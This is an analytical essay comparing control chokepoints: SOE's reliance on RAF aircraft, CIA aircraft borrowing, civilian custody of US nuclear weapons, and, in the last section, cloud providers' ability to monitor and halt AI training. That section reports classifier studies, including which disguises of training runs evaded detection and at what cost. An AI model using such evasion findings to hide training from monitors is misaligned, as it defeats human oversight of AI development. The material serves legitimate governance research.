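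The RAF could do little for either side. From Egypt, only large bombers had the range to carry a useful load to most of Yugoslavia, and Bomber Command wanted them for Germany. Between February 1942 and January 1943 the RAF flew 25 supply sorties. On 22 June 1943 Churchill asked for at least a dozen more aircraft, with "priority even over the bombing of Germany", and soon afterwards set a target of 500 tons a month by September. Portal provided these aircraft and a few more, but opposed taking any others from Bomber Command, and Churchill did not insist. Deliveries averaged only 45 tons a month in the second half of the year, partly because of the weather.

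In November Fitzroy Maclean, Churchill's personal envoy to Tito, recommended supplying only the Partisans. Ritchie sees this partly as an attempt to make the best use of very few flights. The Chiefs of Staff considered Maclean's report in the middle of the month, and Mihailović received no Allied supplies after that. Much of SOE's leadership had favoured him earlier in the year, but SOE could not supply him without the RAF. Control of the aircraft had at last determined what SOE did, and not only how much. This was possible because ministers had reached a decision and it was easy to stop sending planes to Mihailović's men.

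This gave the government control over SOE's part in the war, but much less control over the Yugoslavs. During 1943 the Partisans depended mainly on weapons they took from surrendering Italian troops, which British ministers could not withhold.

SOE struggled with the shortage of aircraft for two years. It ended in 1944 because the Allies now had airfields in southern Italy, close enough for ordinary transport planes to reach Yugoslavia, and because another owner, the Americans, provided about 60 of these planes for the Balkans. The Partisans received between 900 and 1,000 tons of supplies a month from April to September.

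Ritchie, who writes for the RAF, concludes that the Air Staff was right to question SOE's requests, and he has some evidence. After the Teheran conference at the end of 1943, SOE claimed that the Chiefs of Staff had ordered it to deliver 680 tons a month to the Balkans, when its aircraft could carry at most 278. It later had to admit that it had worked out that figure itself from one of their directives. An owner that must give up its own resources has good reason to check such a figure. But Ritchie blames much of the earlier friction on the Allied leaders, who until mid-1943 had not said how important special operations were compared with bombing. The Air Staff had therefore been making a decision that belonged to those leaders, and it naturally gave great weight to bombing.

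### SOE's own hold over de Gaulle's agents

SOE had a similar hold over the Free French. De Gaulle's secret service in London had men who wanted to fight in France, but it relied on SOE to get planes and weapons for them. SOE owned no planes itself, but the French had no other practical way to request one. The French service's head, André Dewavrin, later wrote that the French had practically no means while the English had everything.

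SOE used this position to examine French operations closely. Before an agent left, SOE and de Gaulle's staff had to agree on every detail of his written orders. The Air Ministry never had such a say over SOE's own agents. SOE understood clandestine work well enough to tell whether an order was reckless, and it cared about the result because a careless French network might expose others. Dewavrin, for example, wanted his networks to spread by linking groups of resisters, but SOE's officers thought this would let the German police follow the links from one arrest to the next.

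The Free French also had some power over SOE, because SOE needed their recruits. De Gaulle more than once forbade his men to join an operation because SOE would not tell him everything about it. Each side could stop the other, so they had to stay on reasonably good terms.

### The orders that governed the CIA

The National Security Council (NSC), the president's senior committee on foreign and military policy, set up a covert operations office inside the CIA in June 1948. Its directive, NSC 10/2, allowed propaganda, sabotage, demolition and support for guerrillas, but not open combat by regular forces. Officials chosen by the secretaries of State and Defense were to make sure that operations were consistent with American policy. If they and the CIA's director disagreed, the NSC would decide. In an active theatre of war, the American commander would take charge of them.

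NSC 10/2 also required that the government be able to plausibly deny responsibility if an operation was exposed. This made military aircraft awkward to use, because the government could not credibly disown a plane with air force markings and a serving crew if it crashed in a hostile country. The directive's aims therefore conflicted, since lending military planes kept the CIA dependent on the armed services, but hiding the government's role favoured planes that seemed to belong to somebody else.

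The CIA still needed a great deal from the armed services. A Defense Department memorandum of 6 October 1949, later revised, set the terms for supporting covert operations. A law passed the same year let the CIA transfer money to other departments, so it could pay for what it borrowed. Standing terms make repeated borrowing easier for everyone, but they also give the owner less reason to examine each new request.

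President Eisenhower's NSC restated the CIA's responsibility for covert operations in NSC 5412 of March 1954. A revision of December 1955, NSC 5412/2, required the CIA to give advance notice of major programmes to a small group of representatives of the president and of the secretaries of State and Defense. The group gave policy approval and coordinated the departments' support. On paper, then, the officials who could reject a major programme could also stop the departments from supporting it. Smaller day-to-day requests went through liaison offices in the Pentagon.

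### Prouty's claim

L. Fletcher Prouty, an Air Force colonel, worked in this liaison system from 1955 to 1963. In a press article about his memoir, *The Secret Team*, he describes himself as "their man in the Air Force" when the CIA needed planes and special material. According to the article, he was also the custodian of secret military files on the CIA for nine years.

In his 1973 memoir *The Secret Team*, Prouty claims that the NSC deliberately kept the CIA without military means of its own. The agency would have to borrow what it needed for each approved operation, so it could never become a private army. If he is right, the American government designed this chokepoint on purpose, but it later failed.

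Prouty's job makes him a useful witness to how the CIA obtained planes, but he is a weaker witness to what the NSC intended in 1948 or early 1954 because he took up the post only afterwards. His book is also a polemic, and the story of a sound original plan that the CIA later betrayed suits its argument very well. The subtitle describes the CIA and its allies as "in control of the United States and the world", and a reviewer in Lobster, a British magazine about intelligence and politics, still finds it extraordinary that a senior American officer wrote such a book.

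The directives, which the State Department has published in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, do not show the intention that Prouty describes. NSC 10/2 does not require the CIA to borrow equipment for each operation or forbid it to own any. It provides extra money for the first year and puts the later cost of operations in the CIA's normal budget, which seems an unlikely way to keep the agency from acquiring equipment. NSC 5412/2 fits Prouty's account better, because it made the same officials responsible for approving operations and coordinating military support, but that rule does not show a decision to keep the CIA dependent.

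The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, heard from George Kennan, the State Department planner who did much to bring about the 1948 arrangement for covert operations. Kennan said he had expected the government to use it only when an occasion arose, and perhaps not at all in some years. He had wanted State Department guidance to keep it within bounds, and did not cite a shortage of aircraft as a limit.

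Prouty, who received the requests for aircraft, may well have been right about the effect. If an agency must ask for every plane, the armed services get a chance to object, whatever the NSC intended. But he seems to have mistaken a consequence of the system for its purpose. This is an interpretation, and NSC members could have had a private understanding that they left out of the directives.

### How the CIA acquired means of its own

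According to the Church Committee's history of the CIA, the agency's covert operations office had 302 staff and a budget of $4.7 million in 1949. By 1952 it had 2,812 staff, more than 3,000 contract personnel abroad and a budget of $82 million. Much of the growth came from the Korean War, which created a demand for guerrilla operations in Asia. By 1953, the history reports, the CIA had aircraft, amphibious craft and experienced people for such work.

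The CIA's most important purchase was Civil Air Transport (CAT), a struggling airline in East Asia that two Americans had founded after the Second World War. The agency bought it secretly in 1950, renamed it Air America in 1959, and added Southern Air Transport in 1960. CAT carried paying passengers and freight, so its planes had an ordinary reason to be in the region. Owning the airline gave the CIA deniability and reduced its need to ask the Air Force for aircraft. In a 1961 memorandum, Edward Lansdale, a Defense Department specialist in unconventional warfare, credited the airline with more than 200 flights over mainland China and Tibet.

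The same memorandum, which became public with the Pentagon Papers, describes a CIA base on Okinawa that operated under army cover. It could store, test, pack and deliver supplies from medicine to explosives. SOE also had its own packing stations, but it needed the RAF to deliver the supplies. The CIA in East Asia could now handle both packing and delivery.

The CIA still had to borrow some aircraft after it owned an airline, CAT. When French troops were under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, CAT's civilian pilots dropped supplies to them from large transport planes lent by the US Air Force. The CIA could supply pilots whom the government could disown, but it lacked enough big aircraft, which left the Air Force with some control over the CIA's largest operations.

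Prouty's account goes further than these records. He describes CIA officers working under cover in other departments, where they could help the agency's requests along. In a later interview he spoke of 605 units that looked like parts of the armed forces and had military staff, but were financed and controlled by the CIA. He said that General Lyman Lemnitzer, then the country's highest-ranking officer, had not known there were so many. If this is accurate, the CIA no longer had to return everything after each operation, because a unit on the military's books could keep equipment for the next one. The Okinawa base shows that the CIA did use military cover in this way, but the total of 605 and Lemnitzer's surprise rest on Prouty's word.

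The two kinds of evidence suggest different failures. Buying an airline gave the CIA a substitute for Air Force planes, and the Air Force would almost certainly have noticed that the CIA was asking for fewer of them. Disguised units and officers placed in other departments would have weakened the Air Force from inside, because it would still have supplied the planes while its commanders knew less and less about who was using them.

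SOE could not have followed the first route because, for most of the war, it needed long-range bombers that could carry heavy loads, and every such aircraft in Britain already belonged to an armed service that wanted more. The CIA worked in peacetime, when surplus planes and experienced pilots were easy to find, and often in places that an ordinary transport plane could reach. Substitutes for military aircraft had become so much cheaper that a single, seemingly bankrupt airline made a considerable difference.

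A president could still restrain the CIA after it had its own planes. In April 1961 the agency landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, with bombers under its own control. President Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for the morning of the landing, and the CIA obeyed. He could do this without the Air Force's cooperation, but only because he knew about the strikes beforehand. Ministers dealing with a more secretive service might not know of such plans in time to stop them.

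After the landing failed, Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 57 in June. It gave the Defense Department the main responsibility for any paramilitary operation that needed large numbers of military personnel, or more equipment than the CIA normally controlled. This is much closer to Prouty's principle than anything in the NSC directives, since the CIA's limited stocks now marked the boundary of what it could do alone. But the memorandum dates from 1961, and it presupposes that the CIA already had its own stocks.

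### What the archives leave out

Portal's letter objecting to Savanna survives, as do Dalton's request for 1,200 sorties and the planners' answer. But an officer who knew that the RAF would refuse a plan may never have written it down, so the RAF may have restrained SOE in ways that no file records. Few written refusals could therefore mean that the RAF rarely cared what SOE did, or that SOE stopped proposing plans it expected the RAF to refuse.

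The records of flights that took place are also patchy. 161 Squadron was one of the two RAF squadrons that flew for SOE from England. *Cologne, Aachen, Le Havre* summarises the squadron's surviving figures, which list 1,749 sorties and 49 lost aircraft, but states that the true numbers are higher. Foot reports that most of the evidence on supplies to France has disappeared, along with many of the messages between London and its agents. Officials also read his draft before allowing him to publish it, and he left out some matters to protect other secret services.

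The gap is wider for the CIA, because officials who want to be able to deny an operation have good reason to write little about it. The CIA also left less evidence when it used its own airline's planes instead of the Air Force's. Somebody in the Pentagon had to handle a request for an Air Force plane, and a document might survive, but a flight by the CIA's airline gave the Air Force nothing to approve or refuse. A historian who relied on Air Force files could easily mistake the missing requests for a quiet period.

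## Nuclear weapons divided between two bodies

SOE had explosives but lacked aircraft. After the Second World War, the American air force had bombers that could carry atomic bombs, but a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), kept the bombs. The two sides argued for most of the next twenty years over *custody*, meaning physical possession of a weapon. The right to order a weapon's use was separate and belonged to the president, and the armed services did not at first ask to share it.

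### A civilian commission as owner

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. Congress had rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and run the organisation. The president could direct the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces if he thought national defence required it. The fullest account of what followed is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), which the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) compiled largely from the Defense Department's own records. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, traces a policy of "assertive control" back to the Act.

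The president was the authority here, the air force was the holder and the commission was the owner. But the commission answered to the president, whereas the RAF had its own war to fight, so the president came close to owning the chokepoint himself. He also withheld the payload, while the RAF had withheld the vehicle. Refusal therefore caused little disruption, because a bomber without an atomic bomb could still do ordinary work. The air force would also have found it very hard to get a substitute. A service that lacks aircraft can buy an airline, as the CIA did, but nobody sold atomic bombs, and the law gave the commission control of the material needed to make them.

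The commission knew where its bombs were but knew much less about how the military planned to use them. In 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, complained that the armed services had planned a training exercise with nuclear weapons without telling him. When the Defense Department wanted far more bombs two years later, he objected that the commission had seen no evidence to justify the increase.

### From the storage site to the bomber

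The early bombs came in two parts. A removable capsule held the nuclear core, and a much larger assembly included the explosives, electronics and casing. Neither could produce a nuclear explosion alone. The commission could therefore hand over the assembly, which took a long time to move, and keep the capsule, which a fast aircraft could deliver later.

If the president had decided to use a bomb in 1948, he would have directed the commission to transfer it. The commission and the Defense Department would each have alerted their field offices, which would have alerted the storage site. The commission's custodian would have released the parts to a military team for assembly. A specially modified B-29 would then have carried the bomb to a base within range of the target, and someone would have had to insert the capsule before the attack.

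At first, the paperwork caused only a small part of the delay. President Truman learned in April 1947 that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. Early in 1948 it had two assembly teams. Each team needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb, and an assembled bomb stayed ready for only a short time. General Kenney, the head of the Strategic Air Command, expected it to take up to five days before one bomber could take off and up to thirty days before a full group could attack.

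As assembly became faster, the speed of the handover mattered more. In 1953 the commission estimated that an order would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. The Deputy Secretary of Defense replied that this assumed ideal conditions, since officials would have to reach many people in scattered places during an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 supported his objection, revealing potentially serious delays in authorisation and notification.

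### The argument over "two masters"

General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, set out the services' case in a 1948 memorandum. He wanted a single chain of command from the president to the unit that would fight. He argued that if two bodies controlled one function, confusion might stop them from acting in an emergency, even if both were loyal and careful. He added that crews needed to know the weapons they would use, and that planners needed to store those weapons where the war plans required.

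Lilienthal replied that the bomb was a unique instrument with the widest political consequences, so ordinary military reasoning did not settle who should keep it. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made the more technical argument that the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection, and that skilled civilians who inspected them would also find ways to improve them.

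Truman heard both sides in July 1948 and refused the transfer. According to the diary of James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, Truman had said earlier that month that he did not want to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop ...". Rivalry among the services probably did not help their case. Truman's budget director, James Webb, thought it would be terrible to hand the bombs to services that were fighting one another for position. Forrestal also recorded that the coming election had influenced the decision.

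Bradbury's argument lost most of its force within two years. By 1950 the military had about 1,500 trained people, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. At the Baker storage site, the commission had eleven staff and the military about 500. Lilienthal's argument did not depend on who was better at maintenance. Its weakness was that military custody did not by itself end civilian control, since the Secretary of Defense was also a civilian and the armed forces answered to an elected president. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, was still making this point to President Kennedy in 1961.

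The disagreement was about whether an order is enough or whether a physical barrier is also needed in case somebody ignores it. Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose each of two bodies has a 5 per cent chance of failing to act in time in an emergency. If both must act, the chance of failure rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. But if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting without authority in a given year, requiring both to act cuts the chance of unauthorised use to one in a million.

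The second calculation holds only if the two bodies are independent, and at Site Baker they hardly were. Eleven civilians could not have kept 500 soldiers out of the store, but they did ensure that nobody could take a bomb quietly. An officer would have had to push the custodians aside, a much more serious step than misusing something already in his charge.

### How the military got the bombs

The change began in mid-June 1950, when Truman approved the transfer of 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training. After the Korean War broke out later that month, he let the military store others overseas, and 89 were in Britain by the end of July. The capsules stayed in the United States. In April 1951 he released nine complete bombs, which went to Guam, and made the Air Force's chief of staff his personal representative for their custody. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, found out about the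 request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time Dean arrived.

In September 1952 Truman accepted that the Defense Department should hold all atomic weapons kept overseas, and as many at home as readiness required. President Eisenhower went further, allowing capsules to be kept with the assemblies on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers in June 1953, and approving the storage of complete weapons at bomber bases in the United States in December 1954.

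The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had two main reasons for wanting this. Their commanders planned to use most of their bombs in the first few days of a war, when there might be no time to collect them. They also thought the weapons would be safer if dispersed, because a few central stores would make an easy target for a Soviet surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999) shows how far the weapons were eventually dispersed.

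When officials released the Defense Department's history, they blacked out how the stockpile was divided. Wellerstein (2018), in *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, an archive note on that document, points out that some of the missing custody figures appeared in an earlier study, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

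| End of fiscal year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

Wainstein and colleagues write that civilian custody was rigidly defended in the early years but then gave way "with surprising speed". The commission's own stock kept growing for most of the decade, so it lost its position mainly because nearly all the dispersed weapons went to the military.

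Eisenhower made one exception in August 1955, when he ruled that the commission would keep custody of weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even those stored on military bases. The commission sent small detachments to guard them, and nobody could insert a capsule unless its custodian agreed and was present.

The arrangement worked badly. The Defense Department feared that a civilian's presence aboard a warship would reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. A commander who expected an attack could fly his bombers to safety, but only without their capsules, so they would have to land again to load them before they could strike. In 1956 the commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and the next year Eisenhower extended this to every dispersed site. The high-yield weapons there were still formally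 in civilian custody, but military officers guarded them.

In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred these weapons as well. By then, new designs had begun to remove the physical basis of the division. A *sealed-pit* weapon has its nuclear core built in, so there is no capsule for a second body to keep. A custodian could still hold back a smaller part, such as the plug that completes the arming circuit, but the military unit would have everything else.

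The commission kept a central reserve, which gave it some power to delay. In February 1961 it told the newly elected Kennedy that it would delay carrying out a dispersal order Eisenhower had signed four days before leaving office, so that Kennedy could review it. The Joint Chiefs protested. Kennedy approved most of the plan in May but withheld the additional weapons meant for allied forces, and the commission then delayed again to ask what he had meant by a "substantial reserve". Production was so far behind schedule that the delay did little immediate harm to the dispersal programme, although the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) reports a critical effect on planning for nuclear war. The commission gave up its remaining custody in 1966 and 1967.

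### American bombs on British aircraft

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 but built bombs more slowly than the aircraft to carry them. It had ten bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, but planned a force of 240 long-range jets called V-bombers. Churchill had asked Eisenhower in December 1953 to lend American bombs to make up the shortage. The two governments settled the terms in 1957 and called the arrangement Project E.

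American personnel stored, guarded and maintained the bombs on the same airfields as the British bombers. Eisenhower wrote to Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, that in an emergency the president would decide whether to release them. Each government could therefore veto the use of this part of the force. The president could refuse to release the bombs, and the prime minister could refuse to send the aircraft.

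The British veto was worth less than the American one, because the United States had a large bomber force of its own and could attack without British aircraft. Britain, however, could not use about half of its strategic nuclear force without American consent. In 1949, when the Americans offered bombs in return for a smaller British programme, the British Chiefs of Staff had refused to "depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance". Under Project E, Britain accepted much of that dependence as a temporary measure. The arrangement also slowed any British attack, since the crews had to wait for an American decision as well as a British one. And it tied the V-bombers to the three bases where the Americans had bombs for them, although scattering the aircraft to other airfields would have made them harder to destroy on the ground.

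Even fitting the bombs to the aircraft involved both countries. American law at first prevented officials from giving Britain the weights and dimensions its engineers needed. When the first aircraft arrived for modification, their bomb-bay doors opened about an inch less than specified. This left too little room for some of the bombs, so half an inch had to be cut off each tail fin.

Britain escaped the restrictions by replacing American weapons with its own. By 1962 it had enough powerful weapons for the V-bombers' strategic role, and it withdrew the American ones from that part of the force. Aircraft assigned to NATO kept American bombs for longer, and the last Project E weapons of any kind left service in 1992. Britain could accept the restrictions for a few years because it was already building its own weapons.

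Britain also owned airfields that American bombers relied on heavily. In December 1950 Truman promised not to launch an atomic attack from them without British permission. In 1953 Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, asked for the same right over American nuclear weapons everywhere. The Americans confirmed the promise about British bases but refused the rest, so Britain could veto only attacks launched from bases it owned.

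### Two keys for Thor

Under a separate agreement of February 1958, the RAF operated sixty American Thor missiles in England, each with a range of about 1,500 miles. The missiles had to be ready to fire quickly. Storing a vital part of the warhead elsewhere would have slowed the launch too much, so the Americans left the warheads on the missiles. They kept control through the launch panel, which needed two keys. A British officer held one and an American custodian held the other.

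As with Project E, either side could stop a Thor launch and neither could order one alone. But under Project E the Americans could hold back a whole bomb in a guarded store, while with Thor they held back a key, a few steps from a complete weapon in British hands. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) writes that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of that key. The Defense Department maintained that the agreement between the governments and the custodian's power to prevent a launch together amounted to full possession. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, called the arrangement joint control.

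### Locking the weapon itself

The claim of American custody was harder to defend for weapons on alert aircraft. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander had allowed certain allied squadrons to keep two aircraft ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and the alert plans called for loading them with American nuclear bombs in peacetime. NATO's headquarters defined custody as enough control over access that an unauthorised person would have to use force to get a weapon. An armed American beside the aircraft met this definition, at least formally.

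Congressman Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman at a hearing in February 1960, accepted that a guard beside a parked aircraft was not very different from a guard outside a weapons store. But he said the United States lost possession once the aircraft left the ground. The State and Defense Departments answered that the aircraft would take off only when an enemy attack was imminent, and that the president could then lawfully release the weapon. This was a reasonable answer for an authorised flight, but it did not address the risk that a pilot would take off without authority or that an allied government would overpower the guard.

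Holifield led a group from the committee to inspect the weapons in Europe. In December 1960 the group reported serious doubts that the alert arrangements were lawful, and recommended locks called permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. In June 1962 Kennedy approved the installation of such locks.

These locks open only with the right code. Earlier, a custodian removed a part of the weapon and guarded it. The part had to be close to the weapon for a quick response, so anyone who overpowered the custodian got both. Keeping the part farther away made the weapon safer but slower to use. A code avoids most of this problem because a distant headquarters can keep it secret and send it in seconds. The proposals for locks on AI chips use much the same idea.

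The lock did not resolve all of the military's objections. If an attack destroyed the headquarters or its communications, a loyal crew might be unable to use its weapon, the kind of failure Nichols had warned about in 1948. The lock also could not stop anyone from stealing a weapon for its nuclear material, so guards were still necessary.

The older method also survived inside the United States. As late as January 1969, the National Guard, which the states maintain, manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States, including units with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen could not legally have custody of the warheads because they did not work for the Defense Department, so each site had a small federal detachment that controlled access to the arming plug.

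## What a cloud provider can see and stop

A cloud provider's chips may train a dangerous model one month and forecast the weather the next, so the provider must know something about each customer's work to restrain one without turning away all the others. The guard who held the arming plug of a Nike Hercules missile didn't need to ask what the crew would do with the warhead, because it had only one use.

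### Four roles

Heim and colleagues divide the provider's duties into four roles. As a *securer*, it would protect the model weights in its data centre from theft. As a *record keeper*, it would log each customer's use of compute, so investigators could trace who had built and run a system that later caused harm. As a *verifier*, it would check what customers say about their work, such as a claim to have trained several small models rather than one large one. As an *enforcer*, it would withhold the chips for a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

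Providers are better equipped for some of these roles than for others. Billing already requires them to keep most of the necessary records, and they can close an account whenever they like. Their ordinary security probably stops opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues think it is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. A provider can verify who a customer is and how much compute it used, but it would normally have to look at the customer's files to learn what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. For the same reason, it can't identify and block a forbidden model wherever it appears.

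If the police or an intelligence agency identifies a dangerous customer without the provider's help, the provider can still cut that customer off while knowing almost nothing about its work.

### Checking the customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those at banks. The checks would cover only customers using at least as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Egan and Heim expected this threshold to cover a handful of models at first. The government would review it regularly, since better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

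The provider would collect proof that the company exists, the names of its directors and the identity of its *beneficial owners*, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries and ask in broad terms what the compute was for. The provider would keep most of this information to itself and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile to the US Department of Commerce. The profile might include being on a US sanctions or export list, having strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, or requesting far more compute than leading models usually need. The department could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

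Counting compute is relatively easy because providers already bill by the hour for each chip. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

The banks' record suggests that a duty to report achieves little without penalties. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. In 2022, banks and other financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for cloud providers, because only a few large ones would have customers above the threshold.

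A well-funded customer could still hide behind a shell company, a problem banks have struggled with for decades. But there are so few customers of this size that officials could investigate some of them individually, which no government could do for everyone with a bank account.

### One training job from order to shutdown

Suppose a company wants to rent 40,000 H100s for 90 days. It usually negotiates an order this large with the provider's sales staff, so the provider learns the company's name, address and bank details before any work begins. The provider also learns which chips the company wants and how they should be connected. An order for tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network suggests that the company plans to train a large model.

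The provider can also calculate the largest job that the order would allow. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so at the H100's 990 trillion operations a second the upper limit is

40,000 × 990 trillion × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 34 per cent of their full speed, a figure Heim and colleagues use, the job will perform about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. This is just above the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, which the next administration revoked.

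The customer then uploads its code and training data. The provider can measure how much data arrives, but it normally doesn't know what the data contains. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys. The three companies also offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware isolates a customer's data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. A provider that has sold this service may be unable to inspect the job.

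During the run, the provider monitors power, network traffic and the condition of its machines, mainly to keep them working. A large training job is recognisable because thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and regularly exchange results with one another, but send little to the outside world. With a threshold of 10²⁶, Egan and Heim's two warnings would come on about day 43 and day 69, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 86. If the provider counted the chips' full theoretical speed instead of the computation they actually performed, the customer would seem to reach it on day 29, so a rule has to specify which to count.

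The provider never learns what the model is for. A model meant to write advertisements and one meant to help design a pathogen could use the same chips for the same number of days. The customer may have declared a purpose, but Egan and Heim accept that a provider would find it hard to verify.

If the government orders a shutdown on day 60, the provider can revoke the customer's access through the software that manages the machines. It could also slow the job or take away some of its chips while officials investigate. But developers save copies of the weights during training, and a customer that has already downloaded a recent copy can continue elsewhere if it finds enough chips. If nobody intervenes, the customer downloads the finished weights, and the provider can see that a large amount of data has left but not that it was a model.

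Heim and colleagues also consider how easily a customer could falsify each kind of information.

| Information | What it tells the provider | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who appears to be renting | Often, for example through a shell company |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The largest job that was possible | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | The probable type and amount of work | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
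| Code and training data | Normally nothing, because it cannot look | Not applicable |

The number of chips a customer uses, and for how many hours, is the most reliable information a provider has, but also the crudest. It still lets the provider ignore the great majority of its customers and concentrate on the few that could be training a leading model.

### Telling training from other work

A customer with 40,000 chips might say that it is simulating the climate or running a finished model for the public. Several studies have tested whether a provider could check such a claim without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that told apart ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers mostly collect such records from jobs they run themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre,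 and in this case nobody was trying to disguise a job.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether training can be detected when it is disguised. It uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. These readings don't directly reveal the code or the data, but they can distinguish training from inference because training has an extra step. After the model produces an answer, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the answer.

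Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other runs as training.

They then invented 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it only on the others. Average accuracy fell to 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed by studying the classifier. Fifteen of the families did little to hide training, but five reduced detection to between 43 and 87 per cent. An authority should worry more about those five than about the average, because a customer trying to hide training would choose the disguise that worked best.

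The experiments were also much smaller than a leading training run. They used about 117 chip-hours in total and no more than eight chips at once, whereas the 90-day job above would use about 86 million chip-hours. A classifier trained on data from one kind of data-centre chip usually recognised training runs on another more than 90 per cent of the time, but one trained on data from a consumer chip often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre hardware. Providers would probably have to retrain their classifiers when new chips arrived.

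The false alarms matter less if the provider checks only its largest customers. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, 10,000 innocent jobs would produce about 306. If only 20 innocent customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, the provider should expect fewer than one false alarm among them, and its staff can call any flagged customer and ask for an explanation.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 from outside the chip by clamping a probe around its supply cables. They made five-second recordings, taking ten million readings a second. From 930 recordings, which covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power while the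 chip updated the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth, which mixed small training updates into inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp raised this to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule, but they wrote it with this disguise in mind, so it may work less well against new disguises.

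Disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would stretch a 90-day job to between 125 and 293 days if large clusters slowed by the same proportion. That would deter a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not a government that could afford the extra rent.

An outside probe is most useful when a developer has its own data centre, because the developer controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. A customer who rents chips normally cannot alter the provider's readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent a developer from sending false readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that an inspector could own the probe. Someone would then have to install and guard it inside the data centre.

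A meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates one. When many chips train a model in step, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with them. In the simulation, a meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm, and hiding it is expensive. The study has not confirmed this on a working data centre, so it is weaker evidence than the two experiments, but it addresses the scale they leave out.

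### Why inference is harder to single out

A provider that can recognise training can usually recognise inference too, but so many customers routinely run inference that detecting it does little to reveal misuse. A bank answering customers' questions and a criminal planning a fraud may run the same model on the same type of chip. Their use differs in the questions and answers, which the provider does not normally see.

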